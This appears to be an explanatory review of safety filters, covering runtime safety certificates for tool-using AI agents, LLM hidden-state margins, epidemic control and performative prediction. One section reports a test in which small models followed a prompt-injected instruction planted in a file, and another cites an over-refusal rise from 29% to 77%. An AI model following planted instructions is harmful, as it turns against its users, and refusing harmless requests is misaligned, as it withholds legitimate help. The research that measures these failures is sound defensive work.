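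The proof assumes that the hidden state changes smoothly over one step and that the classifier has learned the right boundary. Tran and colleagues say that their guarantees concern hidden states and are not strict worst-case guarantees for the text. Stronger corrections, like a large margin, can also make the system too cautious. On a smaller model, the strongest setting cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 25% to 3%, but it raised refusals of harmless requests from 29% to 77% in a test of over-caution. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) adds a margin that keeps the score a set distance from the boundary. Its guarantee covers an idealized model in which the text evolves continuously, and Singh and colleagues state that it does not extend to deployed language models.

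A language model can also choose the settings of an ordinary controller, which then runs the machine. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, treat the language model's mistakes as a disturbance. If the control law has a Lipschitz constant with respect to its settings, a small error in a setting causes only a small error in the command. This assumption makes sense for a speed or a controller gain, but less sense for the number of an operating mode, because mode 3 need not resemble mode 4. They present their argument as a template for proofs, and call the lack of formal stability proofs the field's central open problem.

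### A finite list of states instead of a smooth function

A tool-using agent is a language model that acts by issuing commands, called tool calls, to read a file, change a permission or send a message. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, put a filter between such an agent and its tools without assuming any smoothness. Their method works as follows:

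1. An engineer chooses a few yes-or-no facts about the environment, such as whether the agent can write files and whether it is in a protected directory. Each combination of answers is one state.
2. The engineer lists the possible types of tool call, and for each state and call, the states that could follow. One call, HALT, hands control to a human.
3. A program counts in the logs of earlier runs how often each state followed each call.
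4. Around each set of estimated probabilities, it draws a confidence set that should contain the true ones.
5. It computes the highest probability of harm within a fixed number of calls, for the worst permitted choice of calls and the worst probabilities in the confidence sets.
6. If the result exceeds a chosen budget, it forbids some calls in some states and computes the result again.

The calculation in the fifth step runs backwards from the end of the task. Let V₀(s) be 1 if state s is harmful and 0 otherwise. For a state that is neither harmful nor halted, the bound with k calls left is

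Vₖ(s) = max over permitted calls a, and over q in the confidence set for (s, a), of Σ q(s′)Vₖ₋₁(s′).

The sum runs over the states s′ that could come next, and q(s′) is the probability of each. The bound is always 1 in a harmful state and 0 after HALT.

The result is an upper bound on the probability of harm during one task, whereas an ordinary barrier function guarantees that harm never happens. The bound holds for any agent that uses only permitted calls, so an operator can replace the language model without repeating the calculation.

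Because the method has no notion of distance, it needs separate data for each pair of state and call. Twenty yes-or-no facts give about a million possible states, so an agent with five calls besides HALT has over five million pairs. Collecting 4,000 observations of each would take more than 20 billion calls. Many pairs may be impossible or have only one possible outcome, but the engineer still has to keep the list of facts short.

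### The four assumptions

The proof by Baheri and Wei makes four assumptions:

1. The current state and call fix the probabilities of the next state. Nothing earlier in the run changes them, and they stay the same over time.
2. Harm is permanent, so a system that enters a harmful state stays there.
3. The agent can stop safely in any state that is not already harmful.
4. The environment responds to a call in the same way whichever agent makes it.

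The second assumption is easy to satisfy, because an engineer can add a fact that records whether harm has ever happened and never resets. The fourth assumption fails if a service treats agents differently, for instance by limiting those flagged as suspicious. It also requires the list of calls to include every detail that matters, such as which directory a delete command applies to. A tool that runs any command the agent types is hard to fit into this scheme, because its single name covers almost every possible effect.

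The proof also assumes that the engineer's lists of possible next states are complete. If a list omits a state that can occur, the guarantee no longer holds, however many logs the engineer has. Including extra states only makes the filter more cautious.

### How wide the confidence sets are

Baheri and Wei measure the distance between two sets of probabilities by adding up the differences over all outcomes. The confidence set for a pair contains all probabilities within the radius

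β = √((2/n₀) ln((2ᵏ − 2)R/δ))

of the estimate. Here n₀ is the number of observations, k the number of possible next states, R the number of pairs and δ the allowed failure probability. The formula needs k to be at least 2. If a call has only one possible outcome, there is nothing to estimate.

Suppose each of 96 pairs has 4,000 observations and four possible outcomes, and δ = 0.05. Then

β = √((2/4,000) ln(14 × 96/0.05)) ≈ 0.071.

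Probability added to one outcome has to come from others, so at most half the radius, about 0.036, can move to the most dangerous outcome. If a call could cause harm but never did in 4,000 observations, the method still allows for a 3.6% risk of harm per call. If the agent can repeat the call ten times, the bound on the risk of harm rises to about 30%. With only 100 observations, the radius would be 0.45.

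The logs come from an agent whose choices depended on earlier results, so the number of observations of each pair depends on the outcomes observed. To keep the formula valid, Baheri and Wei fix n₀ in advance and use only the first n₀ observations of each pair. If a pair has fewer than n₀, the confidence set contains every probability distribution over the listed outcomes.

The first test used a small grid with known true probabilities. The filter certified a risk of at most 7.2%, and the true worst case was 0.9%. In two further tests, each with 100 fresh sets of logs, the true risk was always within the certified bound. However, discarding data made the filter forbid more pairs, 50.5% compared with 25.5% for a filter that could use all the data.

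### The file-system sandbox

The main test used a simulated file system. The agent had to change a file in a production directory, but only after getting confirmation. It could do harm by giving itself access to production before that and then writing or deleting, or by a particular combination of deleting and sending. Baheri and Wei recorded 4,000 episodes of a competent scripted agent that never did either. From these logs they built five filters and tested each against a controller that tried to cause harm within ten calls. These are averages over 200 repetitions:

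| Filter | Certified risk | Harm by the hostile controller | Pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the estimated probabilities as exact | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Certifies only the agent that made the logs | 0%, for that agent | 100% | 0% |
| Forbids pairs seen fewer than 10 times | none | 0% | 80.2% |
| Bayesian estimate | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Confidence sets | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

The first filter in the table failed because it treated an outcome absent from the logs as impossible. The confidence-set filter treated such an outcome as possible whenever the engineer had listed it, and forbade about four of the 96 pairs. With any of the five filters, a competent agent completed the task 99% of the time.

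The certified risk of zero probably depends more on the engineer's lists than on the measured probabilities. With the radius worked out above, even one permitted call that might directly cause harm would add several percentage points to the bound. Since the bound rounds to zero, the filter seems to have blocked every listed route to harm or left only very unlikely ones. The logs showed which calls the filter could safely allow, but the engineer specified what could go wrong.

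Baheri and Wei then tested language models as well as the scripted agent, using the same filter. They ran seven controllers for 150 episodes each: the scripted agent, and three small open models, each model at two levels of randomness. In 39 of every 150 episodes, they planted a harmful instruction in a file, an attack known as prompt injection. Without the filter, 0% to 84.7% of episodes ended in harm, depending on the controller. With it, none of the 1,050 episodes did. For a single controller, 150 episodes without harm imply, with 95% confidence, that its rate of harm with the filter is below about 2%.

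Without the filter, the largest model followed the planted instruction in 31 of its 39 attacked episodes. The filter stopped all of these, and the model's success rate stayed at 55.3%. The filter raised the middle-sized model's success rate from 3.3% to 38.7% at its less random setting. That model tended to request access too early, and after the filter blocked the call, it went back and got the confirmation it had skipped. The smallest model never completed the task at that setting, with or without the filter.

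The guarantee also applies to a far more capable model, as long as it can act only through the listed calls. But Baheri and Wei wrote both the sandbox and the list of facts that describes it, so the test mostly confirms that the method works when its assumptions hold. A real file system has many more ways for one call to affect a later one.

### Hidden dependence on history

The first assumption is the hardest to check, and it can fail even in software that looks well behaved. With PHP's stale-data flaw, for example, a response can depend on data that an earlier request left in a worker process, which no engineer would have put on the list of facts.

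Baheri and Wei allow for a limited violation. Let η be the largest difference in outcome probabilities between two histories that lead to the same state and call, measured in the same way as the radius. Over a task of T calls, hidden dependence then adds at most

Tη/2

to the bound on the risk. With η = 0.08 and ten calls, this comes to 0.4, which is eight times the sandbox's whole risk budget of 0.05. To add no more than 0.05, η would have to be 0.01 or less.

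Baheri and Wei measured the figure of 0.08 in the sandbox by comparing outcomes that followed different previous states. It isn't evidence of hidden dependence, because when they shuffled the data to remove any dependence, chance alone often produced larger differences, with a 95th percentile of 0.20. But the test is also too noisy to show that η is below 0.01. By the radius formula, estimating the probabilities that precisely would take about 200,000 observations of each pair for every history compared.

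The test can find larger faults in a list of facts. When Baheri and Wei removed the fact that records confirmation, four of the seven pairs with enough data showed a significant dependence on the previous state. With that fact included, none of fifteen did. They point out that the test cannot detect dependence on anything further back or on calls missing from the logs, so passing it does not prove that the list is right.

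### When the software changes

The certificate holds only while the environment, the interface, the permissions, the list of facts and the definition of harm stay the same. An operator can replace the language model freely, but a new version of the file system invalidates the logs.

Suppose a call led to a dangerous state 1% of the time before an update and 10% of the time after it. With the radius of 0.071, the upper bound on the risk computed from the old logs is about 4.6%, less than half the true value. New observations would not correct the bound, because the method keeps the first 4,000 and discards later ones. The method doesn't learn while the agent runs, and Baheri and Wei leave tightening the filter online to future work.

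If a filter blocks every listed route to harm, its protection survives an update that changes only the probabilities, because no sequence of permitted calls leads to a harmful state. The protection fails only if the update lets a call do something the engineer did not list, such as sending a copy of a file elsewhere when it reads the file.

Software also has version numbers, so an operator can keep an agent on an old version, test the new one separately, collect fresh logs and then switch. A drone's filter needs extra margin to cover the delay before it detects a change, but advance notice of a software update removes that delay. This works less well for an outside service that changes without notice.

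Emergency fixes leave little time to collect logs on the new version before updating. In October 2026, an operator who delayed a PHP update to collect those logs would have kept running a version that attackers were already targeting. The operator could instead update at once and halt the agent until the logs were ready, since stopping is safe under the third assumption. That is reasonable for an agent that edits files on request, but stopping an agent that installs security fixes or keeps a hospital's servers running may itself cause harm.

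## Do social environments satisfy the assumptions?

People can change their behaviour at any time, whereas software usually stays the same until somebody updates it. The controller itself may cause people to change. Researchers have nevertheless applied barrier functions to epidemics and to robots that move among other agents.

### Keeping infections below a limit

Ames, Molnár and colleagues (2020), in *Safety-Critical Control of Active Interventions for COVID-19 Mitigation*, treat an epidemic as a system whose command is the strictness of public restrictions. Their simplest model divides a population of N people into S who can still catch the disease, I who have it and the rest, who have recovered. The number infected changes at the rate

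dI/dt = b(1 − u)(S/N)I − cI

where b is the transmission rate, c is the recovery rate, and the command u runs from 0 (no restrictions) to 1 (full isolation). The safe set allows at most 200,000 people in the United States to be infected at once, so h = 200,000 − I. The filter chooses the smallest u that passes the barrier test. With b = 0.33 and c = 0.2 per day, and almost everyone still susceptible, holding infections at the limit takes u = 0.39, a 39% cut in transmission.

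They fitted the model to US case counts from spring 2020 and estimated u from data on people's movements. In simulation, the filter kept infections within the limit, while lifting restrictions at a steady pace led to a much higher peak. They also used a more detailed model to cap hospital patients and deaths, in which lifting restrictions steadily more than doubled deaths in California and Texas.

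The guarantee assumes that b, c and N are constants and that the authorities can set u. The spring data barely constrained N, the number of people the epidemic can effectively reach. Values from 7.5 million to 330 million all fit well. Other things being equal, the time restrictions must last is proportional to N, so the data left their duration uncertain by a factor of 44. Ames and colleagues used 7.5 million, and their simple model then predicted that all restrictions could end by mid-July. *Safety-Critical Control of Compartmental Epidemiological Models with Measurement Delays* (Molnár, Singletary and colleagues, 2020) fitted the same model to data up to August and used 33 million.

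The other constants also changed. Molnár and colleagues write that infections grew from a few thousand to over 100,000 within 11 days in mid-March. With the constants they fitted to the later data, infections can grow at a rate of at most 0.13 per day, or about fourfold in 11 days.

Nobody measures u directly either. Time spent at home was a good proxy for it in the spring, but over the summer the movement data no longer reflected how much people were doing to limit infection. Ames and colleagues explain that people had adapted and were also wearing masks and distancing when they went out.

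Small errors in u can raise infections substantially. Suppose that almost everyone is susceptible and that transmission falls by two percentage points less than the filter specifies. Infections then level off near 300,000 instead of 200,000 with the α of 0.02 per day that Molnár and colleagues use, and near 207,000 with an α of 0.2. As with the cart, a bounded error enlarges the set within which the system stays. Molnár and colleagues prove this for errors in the predicted state, but their simulations include no such errors.

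*Robust Safety-Critical Control of Networked SIR Dynamics* (Samadi, Butler and Paré, 2026) adds a margin for errors. In its simulation of three connected populations, at most 45%, 35% and 40% of people may be infected at once. The command raises the recovery rate, for example through treatment or quarantine. One version of the margin is constant, and the other grows when infections are rare, because small outbreaks are hard to count. Both kept infections below the limits, but the second used 47% more total effort.

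These runs give little support to the guarantee. The filter assumes that the error never exceeds 0.15, but the simulated noise is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, so it exceeds 0.15 in magnitude 88% of the time. The populations probably stayed safe because the noise is independent from one tiny time step to the next and mostly cancels out. Under-reporting doesn't cancel out, because it always errs in the same direction. The maximum efforts of 0.55, 0.77 and 0.41 are also too small for the paper's sufficient condition, which requires about 0.75, 1.20 and 0.95 with the constant margin.

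### A new variant and a 14-day delay

Case counts lag infections because people develop symptoms and get tested days after they catch the disease. Molnár and colleagues estimated this delay at 11 days. Their filter uses the model to predict the present state from the old data, which works only if the model was right throughout the delay.

Suppose infections have been growing at 0.1 per day and the latest count, 14 days old, is 1,000. The model predicts 1,000 × e^(0.1 × 14), or about 4,100 infections today. But if a new variant raised the growth rate to 0.2 just after that count, there are now about 16,400, four times as many. If the limit is 10,000, the filter's estimate is well below it even though actual infections have already exceeded it. At a recovery rate of 0.2 per day, even full isolation would take two and a half days to bring infections back down to 10,000.

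The margin the cart needs for a delayed response to a jump levels off at the size of the jump, however long the delay, but here the error grows exponentially with the delay. A delay of 21 days would make the true number eight times the prediction.

### A robot among agents that react to it

*Safe Multi-Agent Interaction through Robust Control Barrier Functions with Learned Uncertainties* (Cheng, Khojasteh and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot crossing an area where other agents are moving. The safe set contains the states in which the robot can still match an approaching agent's speed before the two get too close. A Gaussian process learns how each agent's motion differs from a simple model, and the filter guards against every motion inside a 95% confidence region.

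In 1,000 simulated runs with 3 to 12 other agents, the robot collided in 1.5%, compared with 15.0% for a filter that ignored the uncertainty. The runs used no human data. About half of the agents headed for their goals without trying to avoid collisions, and the others avoided collisions using their own barrier functions.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the normal distribution is a strong assumption and that many real agents have several distinct options. For example, a pedestrian facing the robot may step left or right at 1 metre per second. If both are equally likely, the average sideways speed is zero, even though the pedestrian will move to one side. A region wide enough to cover both options may leave the robot no way through. If the pedestrian has been stepping left for a second, the model narrows its region around that motion, and the pedestrian's velocity then jumps if they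 change their mind and step right.

They also treat each agent's motion as an uncertain function of that agent's state. But an agent that avoids collisions also reacts to the robot, so its behaviour depends partly on the robot's filter. The settings of the Gaussian process were fitted to simulated encounters before the robot was given the new filter. If people gave way more often to a cautious robot, or learned that they could safely walk in front of it, those encounters would no longer describe their behaviour.

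### Lucas's argument about policy

Economists faced this problem in the 1970s, when they estimated equations from past data and used them to simulate new policies, assuming the coefficients would stay the same. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that this assumption is unjustified, because the coefficients summarize people's decisions, and those decisions depend on what people expect. A new policy changes what it is sensible to expect, so it changes the coefficients too.

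His best-known example is the relation between inflation and output. A seller who sees the price of her goods rise can't tell whether demand for them has grown or all prices are rising. She produces more only to the extent that she believes demand has grown. Output therefore rises above its trend only when inflation is higher than people expected.

Suppose every percentage point of unexpected inflation raises output by half a percent, and people expect 2% inflation. In the data, years with 4% inflation have output 1% above trend. A government that sees this may hold inflation at 4% permanently, but once people expect 4%, output returns to trend. If people always expect last year's rate to continue, keeping output 1% above trend requires inflation of 4% in the first year, 6% in the second and 8% in the third. A filter that used inflation to keep output above a minimum would eventually have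 no acceptable commands left.

Policy also changes the slope of the relation. In Lucas's model, the slope is proportional to

R/(R + G)

where R is the variance of individual prices around the general level and G is the variance of unexpected changes in that level. If the two are equal, the fraction is 1/2. If an erratic policy triples G, it falls to 1/4, because sellers now attribute more of each price rise to general inflation. For a safety filter, this is an error in the effect of the command, like the one a drone's unknown payload causes.

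Lucas also noted that forecasters rarely used the available figures from before 1947, even though more data should in theory always sharpen the estimates of fixed coefficients. They often refitted their equations and corrected the constant terms by the average of recent errors. Lucas thought their short-term forecasts were good because they kept adjusting for drift. Keynesian economists later questioned whether his argument explained why inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s.

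He thought economists could still estimate how people behave under a policy that follows a stable rule people understand. A safety filter is such a rule as long as its designer doesn't change it. Data gathered while the filter is in use can therefore be informative, even though data from before its introduction may mislead. A filter that learns keeps changing its own rule, so people may be responding to an earlier version.

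### Retraining on a population that responds

A branch of machine learning called performative prediction studies this loop. Perdomo and co-authors founded it in 2020, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, survey the results. A model with parameters θ goes into use, people respond, and their responses produce data with some distribution D(θ). The main assumption is that

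W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

for any two models. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the data points of one distribution to turn it into the other. The inequality is a Lipschitz condition, and its constant ε, the sensitivity, limits how strongly the population responds to a change in the model.

Suppose the designer repeatedly fits a new model to the data that the last one produced. Perdomo and co-authors proved that the models converge to a single stable one if

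ε < γ/β

where γ is the minimum curvature of the training loss as the parameters change, and β limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes with the data. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. With any of the three assumptions removed, the models may never settle.

Suppose a navigation app publishes one number, the expected delay on a road. If the app fits its forecast by least squares, γ and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. Suppose also that drivers avoid the road when the forecast is long, and the true delay is 30 minutes minus half the forecast, which makes ε 0.5. If the app first forecasts 5 minutes, drivers crowd onto the road and the delay is 27.5 minutes. When the app then forecasts 27.5 minutes, the delay drops to about 16. The next delays are about 22 and 19 minutes, and they converge to 20, where the forecast is correct. If drivers respond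 more strongly, so that the delay is 44 minutes minus 1.2 times the forecast, a forecast of 20 minutes is still correct, but each round makes any error 20% larger.

The app can converge and still be unsafe. If an ambulance route needs the delay to stay below 25 minutes, the app has already failed on the first day. Knowing the sensitivity ε could prevent this. Suppose the forecast is 16 minutes, the delay is 22, and ε is at most 0.5. Changing the forecast by 4 minutes can then change the delay by at most 2, so it stays at or below 24. A designer who knows ε can thus limit the jumps that the controller causes by updating the controller in small steps, but a drone's designer can't limit the size of the next gust of wind.

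This protection disappears if the response has a threshold. Suppose the delay is 30 minutes if the forecast is below 20 minutes, and 10 minutes otherwise. Raising the forecast from 19.9 to 20 minutes then cuts the delay by 20 minutes, and no published forecast can come true. Economists proved in the 1950s that a correct public forecast must exist if the response is continuous.

The theory also assumes that the same model produces the same distribution, whatever came before it. This may not hold if people have stopped trusting a forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe extensions to populations that respond over time, and to reinforcement learning, where the controller's policy changes the dynamics.

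### Whether anyone can know the sensitivity

For a large neural network, even the form of the condition is doubtful, because people never see the parameters, and two networks with very different parameters can make identical predictions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) argues that none of the big applications justifies assuming a sensitivity to parameters, and assumes a sensitivity to predictions instead. It notes that people often respond to decisions based on the predictions, but leaves that case to future work. A very small change in a prediction can reverse a decision. If a bank lends to everyone with a score of at least 60, a change from 59.9 to 60 turns a refusal into a loan.

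To estimate ε, a company can deploy two models and divide the distance between the resulting data distributions by the distance between the models. As with any Lipschitz constant, comparing one pair gives only a lower bound. The company also has to separate the response to the model from everything else that changed in the meantime. The cleanest way is to assign models to people at random, but that is not always possible. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) cites a 2024 method by Gary Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner for estimating such effects without randomization, but a barrier filter would still need an upper bound on ε.

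Accurate predictions would not answer this question either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a designer can find predictors that influence social outcomes and still predict them rigorously. It also proves that such a predictor can be well calibrated (its stated probabilities match what then happens) and still have the largest possible prediction loss. So a learned model that passes every check against the data may have steered people into a state where they are harder to predict than they need to be.

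### Why a population may change more slowly than its members

The case for smoothness is stronger for large groups than for individuals. If 10,000 people each decide independently, with even odds, whether to go out, the share who go out typically varies by about half a percentage point from day to day. Similarly, if loan applicants' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, moving the loan cutoff by one point changes the decision for 1% of applicants, although each of those decisions changes abruptly.

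Averaging fails when people react to the same event or to the rule itself. A government announcement can send everyone home on the same day. If 20% of applicants have learned that the cutoff is 60 and worked their scores up to just above it, raising the cutoff to 61 changes the decision for at least 20% of applicants instead of 1%.

Even a new variant usually takes over gradually. Suppose it starts with 1% of infections and grows at 0.2 per day while the old one grows at 0.1. It takes about 46 days to reach half of all infections, so the overall growth rate rises slowly. A filter that always assumes 0.1 would eventually underestimate infections fourfold, as before. But if it used the true overall growth rate at the time of its latest data, infections would never exceed its prediction by more than 27%, even with a 14-day delay. In this example, learning online removes most of the error, and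 a margin could cover the rest.

Lucas expected people to adapt slowly in most cases, so he thought short-term forecasts could work. But he also gave exceptions, such as an income tax surcharge that the government announces as temporary. People immediately spend a larger share of their remaining income because they expect their after-tax income to recover soon.

Slow adaptation helps the barrier test, which needs only the current rate of change of h. It helps less with the assumption that h is valid, which requires a safe command to remain available for as long as the filter runs. In the epidemic example, holding infections at the limit requires a 39% cut in transmission. If people gradually tire of restrictions until the strictest rules cut transmission by only 30%, the filter can track the decline and still have no safe command. Infections at the limit would then grow by about 3% a day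 even under the strictest rules.
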